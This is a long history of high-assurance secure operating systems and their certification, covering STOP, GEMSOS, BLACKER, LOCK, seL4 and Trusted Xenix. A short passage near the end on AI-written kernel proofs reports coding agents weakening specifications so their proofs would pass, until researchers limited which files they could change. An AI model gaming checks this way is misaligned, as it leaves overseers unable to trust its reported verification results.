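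Britain and the United States each issued another certificate at EAL5 augmented in 2008, Britain in March and the United States in July. "Augmented" meant that the evaluators had also assessed BAE's procedures for fixing flaws and had done independent testing to a stricter standard. Both certificates included the Labeled Security Protection Profile. The British evaluators could reuse some earlier results because the security functions had changed little since version 6.1.E.

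The next version received a lower assurance level, EAL4 augmented. Communications Security Establishment Canada's *EAL 4+ Evaluation of BAE Systems STOP OS v7.3.1* (2012) covered only the software, without specified hardware. The reason for the lower level was probably commercial. BAE's announcement, in Dark Reading's *BAE Systems STOP OS Secure Application Platform Achieves Common Criteria EAL 4+* (2012), described the rating as the highest that countries recognized under their mutual agreements. Foreign governments did not have to accept the parts of an evaluation above EAL4, so the extra work gained BAE less abroad, and Honeywell had made a similar calculation about A1.

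The Canadian certificate covers STOP 7.3.1's resistance to casual or inadvertent attempts by unsophisticated attackers, but not to determined attacks by hostile or well-funded ones. This excludes a foreign intelligence service's attack on a military guard, so the certificate alone is weak support for using STOP in a guard.

### Inside a guard

Suppose a guard built on such a kernel connects a Top Secret network to a Secret one. Each network connection has a single label, and a separate process at that label handles its traffic. When a message arrives from the Top Secret network, the system stores it in a Top Secret file, which the process on the Secret side cannot read. A filter program then checks the message against the release rules. If the message passes, the filter relabels it Secret, and the Secret-side process can read it and send it on.

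The filter is a trusted subject because it moves information to a lower classification level. The kernel ensures that messages cannot bypass the filter. If an attacker on the Secret network takes over the process that handles traffic there, that process still runs at Secret, and the kernel will not let it open the Top Secret file.

This arrangement avoids most of the difficulties of a general-purpose multilevel system. The supplier can write the main application to fit the labels instead of adapting hundreds of office programs. Few people other than administrators log in, and nobody needs to write programs on the machine or bring in their own. An organization can also spread the cost of one guard over everyone on the networks it connects, whereas it pays for secure workstations per user.

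The restriction on programs also makes covert channels easier to manage. In its *Certification Report No. CRP242 XTS-400 STOP Version 6.4(UKE)* (2008), CESG, the British certification body, acknowledged several channels that earlier versions had also contained. It judged that noise from normal activity would usually make them unusable. Administrators could slow some of them with a delay setting. For timing channels, CESG advised strict control over which programs anyone brought onto the system. This is easy on a guard, but it would have made a time-sharing service for programmers much less useful.

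Certification also suits a machine that rarely changes. Installing an unevaluated patch invalidated the British certificate, even if the patch improved security. Operators have fewer reasons to change the software on a single-purpose device than on a general-purpose computer, but urgent security fixes still present the same problem.

However, the kernel cannot check whether a message is really Secret. If the filter wrongly approves a Top Secret document, the document leaks even though the kernel has enforced every rule. BAE sold a package called SAGE to help developers write such filters, but CESG stated that its certificate did not cover SAGE. The certificate was therefore evidence that the networks were separate, but not that the guard released only the right data.

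The filters have also become more complicated. According to BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* page, its current guard handles chat, structured XML documents, surveillance imagery, email and web traffic, and customers can plug in other content filters. Software that interprets all these formats can be large, and it is exposed to whatever an attacker puts in a message. The National Security Agency's "Raise the Bar" requirements set rules for how this part of the guard filters, sanitizes and breaks down data.

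### What BAE sells now

BAE launched its current guard, the XTS Guard 7, in August 2019. ASDNews' *BAE raises the bar for multi-domain cybersecurity with XTS G* (2019) says it was initially meant to give US intelligence organizations access to geospatial imagery across classified and unclassified networks. The larger model connects up to 22 separate networks or enclaves, and a rugged model is for aircraft, ships and vehicles. BAE reports hundreds of XTS Guard deployments with the US Department of Defense, intelligence agencies, coalition partners and foreign militaries. That is far more than SCOMP sold, although the figure is the seller's own and counts installations over many years.

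STOP is now a 64-bit system. In 2026 BAE Systems also offers it separately, with free trials and with licenses for companies that want to build it into their own products. The company says STOP's kernel is less than a tenth the size of Linux's and suggests using the system for multilevel file servers and industrial control systems. BAE Systems' brochure *Cybersecurity Products* (2017) mentions STOP's use in "the world's largest aviation program" without naming the program. STOP 8.8.2 has a Canadian certificate that runs from September 2023 to September 2028, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*.

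Some of BAE's boundary products do not depend on STOP. The software for its one-way XTS Diode runs on both STOP and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, according to BAE Systems' *Cybersecurity products portfolio*. The company also sells XTS Redback, a modified version of Red Hat that follows US and Australian security guidance. In June 2024 its XTS IRIS, part of a hardware-based product line, passed the British evaluation for equipment that protects classified government data, according to ASDNews' *BAE Newest Cross Domain Solution Passes UK CAPS Evaluation* (2024). STOP therefore competes with hardened Linux and specialized hardware even in the market that suits it best.

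## GEMSOS, an A1 kernel built into other products

Honeywell sold SCOMP as a complete machine. Gemini Computers also sold machines, but it designed its security kernel, GEMSOS (Gemini Multiprocessing Secure Operating System), so that other manufacturers could build it into their own equipment. Roger Schell, who had commissioned the Anderson panel and started Project Guardian, developed the kernel in the mid-1980s.

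The National Computer Security Center rated GEMSOS A1 as part of the Gemini Trusted Network Processor and issued its final report on June 28, 1995. Aesec, a California company where Schell later worked, now markets the kernel. Most of the published detail about GEMSOS comes from Aesec or its staff.

### Layers, rings and processors

*Secure Archival Storage System Part II* (Schell, Cox and Perdue, 1981) described an earlier kernel for a different microprocessor, the Z8002. The kernel enforced only the mandatory rules and left discretionary control to a layer above. Each of its layers depended only on those beneath it, so people could analyze the system from the bottom up. GEMSOS follows the same plan and has 14 layers, according to Aesec's 2010 data sheet, *GEMSOS Security Kernel RTOS*.

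GEMSOS relies on the segment descriptors and four privilege levels of the Intel 80286 and its successors, rather than on a special module like SCOMP's. Aesec says in *Operating System Security Advantages of GEMSOS Security Kernel Over Other Kernels* (2017) that Schell advised Intel on these features, and quotes two Intel designers who credited Multics as their inspiration.

The kernel runs at the most privileged of four levels. It constructs eight rings from the other three, according to *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture* by Heckman, Schell and Reed, which cites the government's evaluation report. A manufacturer can put its own trusted software in the inner rings and ordinary applications in the outer ones.

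GEMSOS can manage up to eight processors. A kernel that only one processor can enter at a time soon becomes a bottleneck on a multiprocessor machine, so GEMSOS lets several processors run kernel code at once and locks shared data only briefly. The abstract of *Security kernel for a multiprocessor microcomputer*, an early paper on a kernel for the 80286, reports that initial performance data show the design works but gives no figures.

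In *Trusted Guard Gateway (TGG) Technology Assessment*, an outside survey for the Defense Communications Agency, Solo and Eldride (1989) calculated that GEMSOS machines could handle between 1,000 and 48,000 network packets a second, depending on the hardware. They expected the network boards to reach their limits first on all but the slowest machines.

Class A1 also required protection against tampering before the system reached the customer. Gemini shipped the kernel on encrypted volumes with a cryptographic seal, a checksum that an attacker cannot forge without the key. At startup, the machine tests its hardware and firmware, then checks the seals on the boot volume and the kernel modules. If any of these checks fails, the machine shuts down, and an administrator has to follow a recovery procedure.

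### Separate labels for reading and writing

Every object in GEMSOS has a permanent label with a secrecy part and an integrity part, each made up of a level and a set of categories. The integrity part follows the Biba rules, which STOP also adopted.

A process has two labels, a read label *R* and a write label *W*. For an object with the label *O*, the kernel applies these rules:

- The process may read the object only if *R* dominates *O*.
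- The process may write to the object only if *O* dominates *W*.

When *R* and *W* are equal, these are the ordinary Bell-LaPadula rules. When they differ, the process is a trusted subject, but only within the range between its two labels. For example, a program that removes sensitive details from reports might have a Secret read label and an Unclassified write label. An attacker who took it over could leak Secret data to an Unclassified file but could not read Top Secret data.

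Heckman and colleagues, who all worked for Aesec, also used integrity categories to keep the steps of a guard in order. An untrusted network program puts incoming messages in a queue with one integrity category. A queue manager moves them to a buffer that also has a second category, and the filter takes them from there. Because the network program lacks the second category, it cannot write directly to the buffer. Several guards can share one machine without interfering with each other if each has its own category.

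The government's evaluation covered only application processes whose two labels were equal. According to Heckman and colleagues, the evaluators noted that GEMSOS also correctly confined processes whose labels differed to the range between them. A guard's filter needs such a range, so the filter must be evaluated separately, even on an A1 kernel.

### What the buyer had to add

The evaluators rated the Gemini product as an "M-component", a part of a network that supplies mandatory access control and leaves other security functions to other parts. The buyer had to add discretionary access control, a file system, network software and an audit trail. Much of this can run as ordinary processes at a single label, outside the trusted computing base. A file system can run this way because the kernel checks every segment it tries to open.

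Solo and Eldride's survey shows how much work remained in 1989. GEMSOS stored data in segments of up to 64 kilobytes. Gemini's own machines did not support TCP/IP, the internet protocols. A customer who installed GEMSOS on an IBM AT personal computer could plug in a standard network card, but someone then had to write a trusted driver for it. (In later versions, Aesec says, most of a driver can run outside the trusted computing base.)

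The IBM AT version cost $20,000 to $30,000, and Gemini's larger machines cost up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Solo and Eldride listed a "timely certification schedule" among the product's advantages. They reported that a B3 evaluation had begun in the third quarter of 1988 and was due to finish in the fourth quarter of 1989. The A1 report appeared more than five years after that planned finish.

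### BLACKER

The best-known product that Aesec connects with GEMSOS is BLACKER, a set of devices that the System Development Corporation built to secure the Defense Data Network. In 1989 the Defense Department ran one part of this network for unclassified traffic and three separate parts for classified users that it planned to combine. Encryption between the hosts lets users at different security levels share the same lines, because outsiders cannot read the data on them.

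*Lessons Learned from Building a High-Assurance Crypto Gateway* (Weissman and Levin, 2011) describes how a later system of this general type works. A central controller knows the label of each host and decides which pairs may communicate. It sends a session key to the encryption gateways of each permitted pair, and the gateways encrypt all traffic between the two hosts. The controller has to be highly trustworthy because a mistake there could connect a Secret host to an unclassified one.

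Aesec, the vendor of GEMSOS, says that GEMSOS handled key management and distribution in BLACKER and that the kernel ran inside special NSA cryptographic hardware. No independent source confirms this. MacKenzie and Pottinger do not mention GEMSOS in their account of BLACKER, and they distinguish BLACKER from a classical operating system with a security kernel. Both descriptions could be true if GEMSOS ran in only some of the devices. Aesec's claim is probably correct, because it is specific and the NSA could easily contradict it.

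BLACKER took longer than the Defense Department had planned. In a guide based on work from 1982, MITRE expected improved security devices for the network around 1987. Development began in 1984, and BLACKER received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

The GEMSOS developers had learned from earlier failures to connect formal specifications with code. On Autodin II, a previous network project, the System Development Corporation first gave formal specifications to programmers, who could not understand them. It then hired skilled mathematicians to do the formal work separately. The programmers finished first and had departed from the detailed specification without updating it, so the mathematicians derived the formal specification from the code. Proofs about a specification written this way are of little use for finding design errors before they are coded.

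For BLACKER, the company taught the programmers the formal notation and trained the formal team in the programming tools. The formal team also had to check all specifications and design documents, and later the code of each unit. They spent many hours reading code and found problems early. The people who wrote the proofs therefore knew what the programmers were building, although this review did not mathematically prove the code correct.

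The proofs still took a lot of work, as the team wrote and proved each specification about three times on average before finding the right level of detail. It was also often unclear how to apply the Bell-LaPadula model to a network, where designers must first decide what counts as a subject or an object.

The proofs did not cover BLACKER's encryption functions. The developers considered a policy that included them but had no practical example of a formal specification for such a design. They concluded that writing one was beyond the state of the art and more than class A1 required. The A1 rating was therefore evidence about access control, and confidence in the encryption had to come from the NSA's traditional methods.

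Those methods also conflicted with the way computer security specialists worked. The formal team wanted to keep specifications at the lowest possible classification so that more people could review them, whereas cryptographers were used to secrecy. The team kept the whole-system specifications unclassified, for official use only, but classified the individual device specifications Secret or higher.

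BLACKER did not lead to a series of similar A1 products. By the time it was rated, the NSA had merged the evaluation center's work with its communications security organization. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe other A1 projects as slow or canceled. Aesec now lists BLACKER among the kernel's Cold War deployments but does not give the number of devices or their years of service. In the mid-2000s, Weissman and Levin's project developed its own specification and code for an encryption gateway, which suggests that BLACKER had not become a standard base for such products.

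### The British guards and the Pentagon mainframes

Aesec names two other deployments. The UK Ministry of Defence used GEMSOS in guards for CHOTS, its office automation system, and connected them to classified British cryptographic hardware. At the Pentagon, a system called HSRP used GEMSOS as a communications processor between terminals and IBM mainframes at different classification levels. The kernel's developers adapted it to the mainframes' high-speed channels.

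These accounts also come only from the vendor, which gives no costs, dates or machine counts. If they are accurate, they show that manufacturers could adapt the kernel to quite different hardware. All three deployments were devices with a fixed job, like the guards that became the main market for STOP.

### Carrying the rating to a new version

The government evaluated Gemini's plan for ratings maintenance, under which a vendor could extend a rating to later versions without repeating the full evaluation. The kernel's design should make this easier because each internal data structure is accessible to only one module. A change for a new processor or device should therefore affect few parts of the code, and reviewers can concentrate on those.

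Aesec's *GemSeal Guard*, a proposal for a new guard, states that the plan "has already been used", but it gives no version or date, so the statement is hard to check. It also describes the A1 product as a previous version and says a customer would have to sponsor both the move to new hardware and the accreditation of the result. Even if Gemini once used the plan, the kernel Aesec offers today has no current rating through it.

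The Common Criteria have also replaced the Orange Book, so a vendor can no longer keep the A1 rating by submitting the changes. A new customer could use the old evidence but would have to persuade a different authority to accept it.

### Schell's argument for reuse

In a 2016 magazine column that Aesec quotes, Schell estimated that building and evaluating a high-assurance kernel takes 10 to 15 years and tens of millions of dollars. He argued that once the kernel exists, a manufacturer can use it to deliver a new secure system in a couple of years, which would spread the initial cost over many products.

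The proposed GemSeal guard would let unclassified devices communicate across a classified network. As a packet enters from the unclassified side, the guard seals it with a code that depends on the packet's contents, its label and a secret key. Another guard checks the seal before letting the packet out on the far side. Classified packets have no valid seal, so they cannot leave. Aesec says that only two new functions need to be trusted, one to seal packets and one to release them, while the kernel supplies the key management and the network software can remain untrusted.

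Weissman and Levin give some independent support to the argument for reusing a platform rather than building a new one. They named GEMSOS as one of relatively few accredited platforms for a multilevel host, and warned that designers who built their own would need years. This does not establish that a finished product takes only two years.

BLACKER took seven years from the start of development to its rating. The project is an imperfect test because Gemini was still developing GEMSOS when it began, and BLACKER needed much more than a kernel. Better evidence would be a product that started from the finished kernel and earned a high rating soon afterward. Aesec gives no such timetable for CHOTS or the Pentagon system, and it delivered GemSeal only as a demonstration with pre-production guards.

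The kernel's high assurance gave it no commercial advantage either. In January 2012 the US government's list of approved products for connecting networks of different classification had 19 transfer devices. Heckman and colleagues concluded that most of them ran on low-assurance commodity systems. They regarded this as a serious security mistake, but suppliers could therefore sell such devices to the government without paying for a kernel like GEMSOS.

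Aesec argues that security kernels have proved themselves in use, quoting Schell's statement that at least six systems based on them ran for years against hostile governments without a reported security patch. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because few people outside the government could examine these systems and owners had good reason to avoid patches that would require another evaluation. Aesec also called GEMSOS the only security kernel of this group still on the market in 2017, although BAE was still selling SCOMP's descendant, STOP.

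The completed work has lost value with age. The government evaluated GEMSOS on Intel's 80286, i386 and i486 processors. Aesec says it has since updated the kernel for modern hardware, but the design depends on segmentation, which Intel processors largely disable in the 64-bit mode that most current operating systems use. A buyer would therefore have to pay for new assurance work and perhaps accept the limits of a 32-bit system.

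Aesec's website was still online in early 2026. Aesec's *Collected Resources* offers GEMSOS to equipment manufacturers as protection against attacks such as SolarWinds, but the copyright notice ends in 2021. The latest dated item on the site's publications page is a December 2023 talk at the Rochester Institute of Technology, which urged industry and government to return to security kernels. The site lists no current customer or rating for the updated kernel.

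## What A1 assurance cost in the VAX security kernel and LOCK

Schell had a kernel to sell when he estimated what a high-assurance kernel costs. Two other 1980s projects that aimed for class A1 left better records. Digital Equipment Corporation built a security kernel for its VAX computers and canceled it in 1990, nine years after conceiving it. The LOCK (Logical Coprocessing Kernel) project cost about $23 million and recorded its labor hours by task. Neither system completed an A1 evaluation.

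### Ordinary operating systems in labeled virtual machines

Digital began planning security improvements for the VAX in mid-1979. It first considered running an emulator of VMS, the main VAX operating system, on top of a security kernel. The engineers soon saw that the emulator would cost about as much to develop as VMS itself and would need updating whenever VMS changed. Growing demand for Unix would also have required a second emulator.

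Digital instead built its security kernel as a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several, each with its own operating system (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*). The kernel had to imitate only the VAX hardware, which was simpler than VMS and changed less often.

Each virtual machine had a single label and ran either VMS or ULTRIX, Digital's version of Unix. The kernel compared labels when a virtual machine requested a disk or another device, and it treated a whole virtual disk as one object. A user logged in to the kernel and then connected her terminal to a virtual machine, such as the Secret or Top Secret one. An intruder who took over the operating system in one virtual machine could at worst affect other virtual machines that shared disk volumes with it.

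The VAX was not designed to run virtual machines. Some of its instructions revealed or changed the processor's privileged state without alerting the kernel, so Digital altered the microcode, the low-level program inside the processor, to intercept them. VMS also used all four of the processor's privilege levels, which left none for the kernel. The engineers reserved the highest real level for the kernel and ran the top two levels of each virtual machine at the second-highest. VMS lost little because it used the boundary between its top two levels only to contain errors.

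VAX programs controlled devices by reading and writing special memory addresses. Intercepting every such access would have been slow, so Digital wrote new drivers for VMS and ULTRIX that collected the details of each I/O request and then called the kernel once. This took a few engineer-years, about as much as adding support for a new VAX model.

The finished kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, at least twice the size of SCOMP's trusted software. On a typical day about 40 of the project's engineers and managers did their editing, compiling and document formatting in virtual machines on one VAX 8800, and Karger and colleagues considered the response time adequate. This is good evidence that people could work on the system, but it does not show how much slower a program ran there than under ordinary VMS.

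### Why Digital canceled the kernel

A feasibility study in 1982 was favorable, and a prototype was running by 1984. Full testing at customers' sites began only in late 1989. The tests went well, and the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating. However, they never finished its formal top-level specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines, and they admitted that the formal work and the programming had never been as closely coupled as they wanted.

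Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, canceled the project anyway. In his history *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), he says he did so because the market was too small. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential customers.

By 1990 the VAX models the product ran on were near the end of their commercial life, and newer ones were faster and cheaper. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard local network, and prospective users complained. Many customers were also replacing time-sharing systems with workstations. Digital planned to address these problems, but Lipner did not expect sales to repay the cost.

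Export controls reduced the market further. The State Department restricted exports of operating systems rated B3 or A1, and Lipner thought the rules would have interfered with many sales, even to close NATO allies. The government did not want foreigners to examine these systems in detail, and secure computers abroad could also hamper American intelligence gathering. Vendors therefore had to recover a large fixed cost from fewer buyers.

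The controls also covered the verification tools that the National Computer Security Center (NCSC) endorsed for A1 work. The center required developers to convert their tools to run on Multics while the rest of the field was moving to stand-alone machines, then limited who could see or use the results. Steve Walker, the former Pentagon official who had proposed the center, complained that the government was killing technologies it should promote.

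The long development probably did more damage than the export rules. The old hardware, the missing network support and the shift to workstations would have mattered less if Digital had shipped the kernel in 1985.

### LOCK's labor hours

The NCSC started LOCK to meet or exceed the A1 requirements while running nearly as fast as an ordinary computer. Honeywell won the contract in 1987 and spun off the team two years later as Secure Computing Corporation. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) sorts the hours from more than 318 tasks into categories, which was possible because federal contract rules required audited time records.

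LOCK made its security decisions on a separate computer called SIDEARM. When a program on the main machine tried to open a file, the system queried SIDEARM, which held the authoritative permissions and usually wrote the audit record. Malicious users on the main machine were therefore less likely to reach the decision software. Unix ran outside the trusted computing base (TCB), and a user who worked at two labels had a separate copy of Unix for each. The TCB still contained 115,887 lines of C, counted by statement, though fewer than 1,000 of them ran in the processor's most privileged mode.

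Software development took 211,391 hours, not counting program management and hardware. The team spent 64,448 of them designing, writing and unit-testing the TCB, and another 37,581 on formal assurance. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.58, so the formal work added 58 percent to the cost of the security-critical software. It consisted of three tasks:

- writing the formal specifications and supporting lemmas (21,635 hours)
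- matching the specifications to the code (9,217 hours)
- proving that the design agreed with the security policy, including the analysis of covert channels (6,729 hours)

The 58 percent is too high in one respect, because the 64,448 hours exclude the TCB's share of system engineering and final testing. Smith's broader figure adds the extra assurance work on LOCK's disk encryption and compares the total with all the other software labor. On that basis, high assurance added 26 percent.

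Both figures leave out the cost of an A1 evaluation. Secure Computing was new and struggling, and it feared that evaluators would demand expensive revisions to the documents even though government reviewers had already seen them. It therefore gave the documents directly to customers instead of submitting them for evaluation. The team had also matched specifications to code only for the data structures and two of the TCB's services, so a full A1 effort would have cost more.

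The proofs covered only the design, as class A1 allowed. An attempt to specify the code in Gypsy, the verification language, was too much for the software of the late 1980s. Even the design proofs ran so slowly that one mathematician used three Lisp machines at once. About 61 percent of the Gypsy text consisted of lemmas that the prover needed but human readers did not. Some of the team doubted that the prover was sound, and its output was too long to check by hand. The team had more success with shorter proofs written for other mathematicians. These explained why the design was secure, but they could contain errors that a machine would have caught.

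LOCK ran at about 97 percent of the speed of its hardware vendor's own Unix system on a commercial benchmark, well above the government's target of 80 percent. The comparison favors LOCK, because it had a second processor, SIDEARM, and the Unix system had only one. Still, a buyer willing to pay for the second processor could have mandatory access control with almost no loss of speed.

### What the formal work found

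Smith also counted how the project detected flaws in LOCK's multilevel security mechanisms.

| Activity | Share of multilevel security flaws found | Share of these activities' hours |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Formal design specifications | 25% | 27% |
| Matching specifications to code | 18% | 12% |
| Proofs | 25% | 8% |
| Integration, testing and debugging | 11% | 34% |

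The three formal activities together found 68 percent of the flaws with 47 percent of the hours. The proofs found many flaws for the hours spent on them, but they required the specifications, which took additional hours to write. The figures understate the value of testing because the LOCK team did little of it. The team never systematically tested every access between a set of labels on LOCK, and when it later did so on LOCK's successor, it found numerous flaws.

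LOCK's successor was the Standard Mail Guard, which passed email between Secret and unclassified networks. Smith writes that LOCK was "a solution looking for a problem" by the time it was ready, because military offices had replaced terminals with networked PCs. Turning LOCK into a guard cost about $9 million more over two years, and about half the development effort went into making LOCK faster and more reliable. The first guard went into operation in 1994, and military and government sites around the world later used it. Secure Computing also reused part of the design in Sidewinder, a commercial firewall.

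During one 90-day period of the guard's development, all the teams together found about 205 flaws. The formal assurance team found 39 of them, or 19 percent, although it was a third to a half the size of the testing effort. Only 24 of the 205 concerned multilevel security. (That is 12 percent, though the abstract of Smith's paper says 14.)

The 68 percent and 19 percent figures are consistent because they have different denominators. Formal methods were very good at finding violations of the specified policy, and on the guard, too, they found about half of the multilevel flaws. But that policy did not cover crashes, lost mail or poor performance, which made up most of the flaws. Smith considers the formally assured LOCK too unreliable for serious use, while the guard ran for weeks under load after extensive testing.

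Counting flaws gives a crash the same weight as a leak of Secret data, so the 19 percent figure understates the formal work's value to a military customer. A more serious problem was that the formal analysis of the first release did not cover the guard's main function. The guard's application, like any guard's filter, bypassed the multilevel controls, and the analysis established only that the system enforced the policy except where privileged software bypassed it. Secure Computing later extended the policy to specify how the guard should behave, which made the proofs relevant again.

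### From design proofs to code proofs

The microkernel seL4 is the best-known operating system with the code proof once planned for class A2. A microkernel provides only a few basic services and leaves the rest to ordinary programs.

The seL4 developers reported in 2009 that the proof of about 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years, including 9 for tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. At 225 working days a year, that is about two lines a day, or three and a half excluding the tools and libraries. Specialists in the early 1980s managed two to six lines a day. The labor per line had therefore hardly fallen in 25 years, although the seL4 proof covered a much more complicated program. LOCK's formal assurance took about as much labor in total but covered only a design.

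Better tools had made proof on this scale possible. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, cite a test of programs that solve logical formulas, a basic component of many verification tools. The best such program from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds for 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds on the same machine. Fisher and colleagues also credit the practice of developing the code and the proof together instead of trying to verify a finished program.

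A program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave professional attackers six weeks and the full source code to break into a small drone whose software researchers had rebuilt using formal methods. The attackers had taken over the original drone in flight but could not hack the new version. DARPA excluded physical attacks, and this version of the drone did not yet run the seL4 kernel, so the result supports formal methods in general more than any particular kernel.

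### Proofs written by AI agents

Language models have changed how much work such proofs take. Their success with mathematical theorems is only indirect evidence of this, because a famous theorem already has an agreed statement. For an operating system, someone must also write down what the kernel should do and how the hardware behaves.

Several research groups tested models on single theorems from seL4's existing human-written proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) illustrates why existing models struggled, using a theorem that a human expert proved in three steps. *PROMISE* (2026) tested 223 seL4 theorems, but the strongest model it used was GPT-4.1, which was already old. By July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) had reported better results from giving a whole lemma to Claude Code, a general programming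 agent, than from specialized proof systems.

The most relevant result is the verification of a complete kernel, xv6, a small Unix-like system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified it using Claude Code in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and runs on several processors at once. The proof covers the compiled machine code, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct, and it uses a detailed model of the RISC-V processor. This goes further than class A2, which would have required verification only down to the source code.

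The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework. The two researchers paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, plus rent for several cloud servers. If both are counted for every calendar day, the rate was about 33 lines per person per day, more than ten times the rate for seL4. The comparison is rough because the two proofs differ and nobody has estimated the cost of the researchers' time. The 6,058 instructions they typed to the agents were together about three times as long as their paper.

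The proof exposed 10 bugs in the kernel. One was that the kernel failed to clear the processor's store of recently used instructions when it started a new program, so the processor could execute leftover instructions from a different process.

Keeping the proof up to date also took little effort. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their proof to a new version of xv6 26 times. The 25 updates they could measure took a median of 35 minutes of agent time and a maximum of 12.2 hours. For a small kernel, this largely answers Peter Neumann's objection that a full proof would lag behind the product. But LOCK's TCB was about 17 times larger, and no one has shown that the effort grows only in proportion to size.

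However, the xv6 proof does not cover the property that mattered most for A1. LOCK's formal policy used noninterference, which requires that nothing a Top Secret process does can affect what a Secret process observes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove that one process cannot leak data to another, and xv6 has no labels. The human-written proofs of seL4 do cover confidentiality, so it can be proved for a real kernel. An AI-written proof of a multilevel system would still need a specification of the labels, trusted subjects and permitted downgrades.

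People still have to get that specification right. At one point the agents proved a crash-recovery theorem that was worthless because it assumed a brand-new disk after every restart. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. Agents also sometimes weakened a specification to make its proof easier, until the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files and told the agents which files they could change.

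*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a similar failure in security software that AI agents wrote and verified in Ada/SPARK. An agent swapped two fields in the code that calculates encryption keys for a secure network connection. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the error appeared only when the first encrypted packet failed against a standard program. The Standard Mail Guard had the same weakness three decades earlier. The paper nevertheless estimates that AI agents cut the cost of this kind of assurance by a factor of 20 to 40.

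Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports an even faster project, in which one researcher spent five weeks directing agents that produced machine-checked software and a RISC-V processor design ready for manufacture. No person reviewed the proofs, so Hickey could concentrate on the statements and designs. When agents write the proofs, a project no longer depends on scarce proof-writing specialists, whose shortage Smith counted among the hidden costs of formal assurance, but it still needs people who know what to prove.

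Cheaper proof would have reduced only part of LOCK's cost. Without any formal assurance, the software would still have taken about 173,800 hours, 82 percent of the total, and the guard would still have needed $9 million of further work. Agents can now also write and test much of that code. For Digital, faster development might have mattered more than the savings. It could have brought the VAX kernel to market while its hardware was still current, although it would not have changed the export rules.

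## Trusted Xenix and the division of the administrator's power

Even a fully verified kernel enforces whatever clearances its administrators enter. Administrators also register users, mount disks, repair damaged files and install software, and these jobs need powers that ordinary users lack. Traditional Unix gives all these powers to a single account, root. Xinuos' *Administering privilege* explains that a process running with root's user number, 0, can override every restriction on files and commands. According to Faden, a Sun Microsystems engineer, another problem is that "everyone else is so weak". A program that needs one extra power has to run as root and so receives all the others.

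Labels protect little on such a system. Anyone who controls root can relabel a Top Secret file, raise a friend's clearance or replace the kernel. An attacker who isn't an administrator may gain that control through a flaw in any program that runs as root.

In the mid-1980s IBM built a labeled Unix without an all-powerful root account. *Design and Implementation of Secure Xenix* (Gligor, Chandersekaran and colleagues, 1987) describes it as an experimental system for the IBM PC/AT, a desktop computer. It later became a product called Trusted Xenix.

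### What B2 and B3 required

The Orange Book did not require vendors to divide administrative power at B1 or below. A vendor could therefore earn a B1 rating for a Unix system that had labels but kept root. The standard did require an audit trail that could record what operators and administrators did, but the trail was a weak check on anyone who also managed it.

Class B2 required the trusted computing base (TCB) to support separate operator and administrator functions. Class B3 added a separate security administrator role. Administrative staff could use that role's powers only after taking a deliberate step that the system could record, and the role could include other work only if it was necessary for the security work.

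Gligor (1989) explained these rules in *Guide to Understanding Trusted Facility Management*, written for the National Computer Security Center. Their main purpose was to limit the damage from bad code. A program that runs with an administrator's privileges can change the tables of clearances and labels, so administrators should run only trusted programs in that role. They need a second account, without special privileges, for ordinary work.

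Separation also reduces the number of people a site must trust completely. If operators and administrators share one set of commands, the person who changes the tapes at night can also change clearances, so the site has to vet both groups to the same standard. At B2 the separation is only one-way, because an administrator can still log in as an operator.

The B3 rule also shrinks the TCB. Administrative functions that cannot affect security, such as billing, must move out of it, so evaluators don't have to examine them as closely.

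### Six roles in place of root

Gligor recommended a finer division than either class required:

| Role | Main powers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| System programmer | Installs, configures and repairs the TCB | Should work only in maintenance mode, under outside supervision |
| Security administrator | Registers users, sets clearances and the label limits of devices, reclassifies files | Cannot use the audit files |
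| Auditor | Chooses which events the system records, manages and analyzes the audit files | Cannot set clearances |
| Secure operator | Starts and stops the system, mounts labeled disks and tapes, sets a device's label within fixed limits | Cannot change those limits, or the contents of files during a backup |
| Account administrator | Runs billing and usage statistics, may enable or disable accounts | Cannot set clearances |
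| Operator | Backs up users' disks, adjusts storage quotas, installs users' software | Cannot change the data on which the TCB bases its decisions |

The auditor's independence matters most because a security administrator who also controlled the audit files could abuse the position and then erase the evidence. Gligor called combining the two roles "obviously undesirable" but noted that the Orange Book did not forbid it in any class.

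He suggested giving the audit files a level above every level that the site uses for data. The mandatory rules would then keep everyone but the auditor from reading them. The auditor also sets the delays that slow covert channels, because whether a channel needs auditing depends on how fast it is. A Top Secret program could leak information through the account administrator's bills by encoding it in its use of the machine, so the system has to mark all billing output with its highest label.

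Each administrator needs a personal password, because if everyone on three shifts shared one for the operator role, the audit trail would not show which of them had acted. Trusted Solaris, a later system, used roles that authorized users had to assume explicitly.

### How Secure Xenix worked

Gligor was also the first author of the Secure Xenix paper, and his guide probably draws heavily on that project. Lee (1999), in *Essays about Computer Security*, describes the system in detail. Only its system security administrator could set clearances and assign users to groups. A separate trusted systems programmer configured the machine in maintenance mode, and the system automatically disabled that role's functions when maintenance ended. Other administrative users handled the remaining work. Class B2 would have allowed IBM to combine the programmer and security administrator roles.

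Dividing the staff's duties works only if the software also divides privilege instead of granting all of it or none. Lee estimates that practical secure systems have about 30 distinct privileges. In one Unix-like design, for instance, a process needs a specific privilege to stop any process other than itself or one it started. That privilege does not let it relabel files. Gligor cites a 1987 paper by members of the Secure Xenix team, *Unix Without the Superuser*, as an example of attaching such privileges to individual processes.

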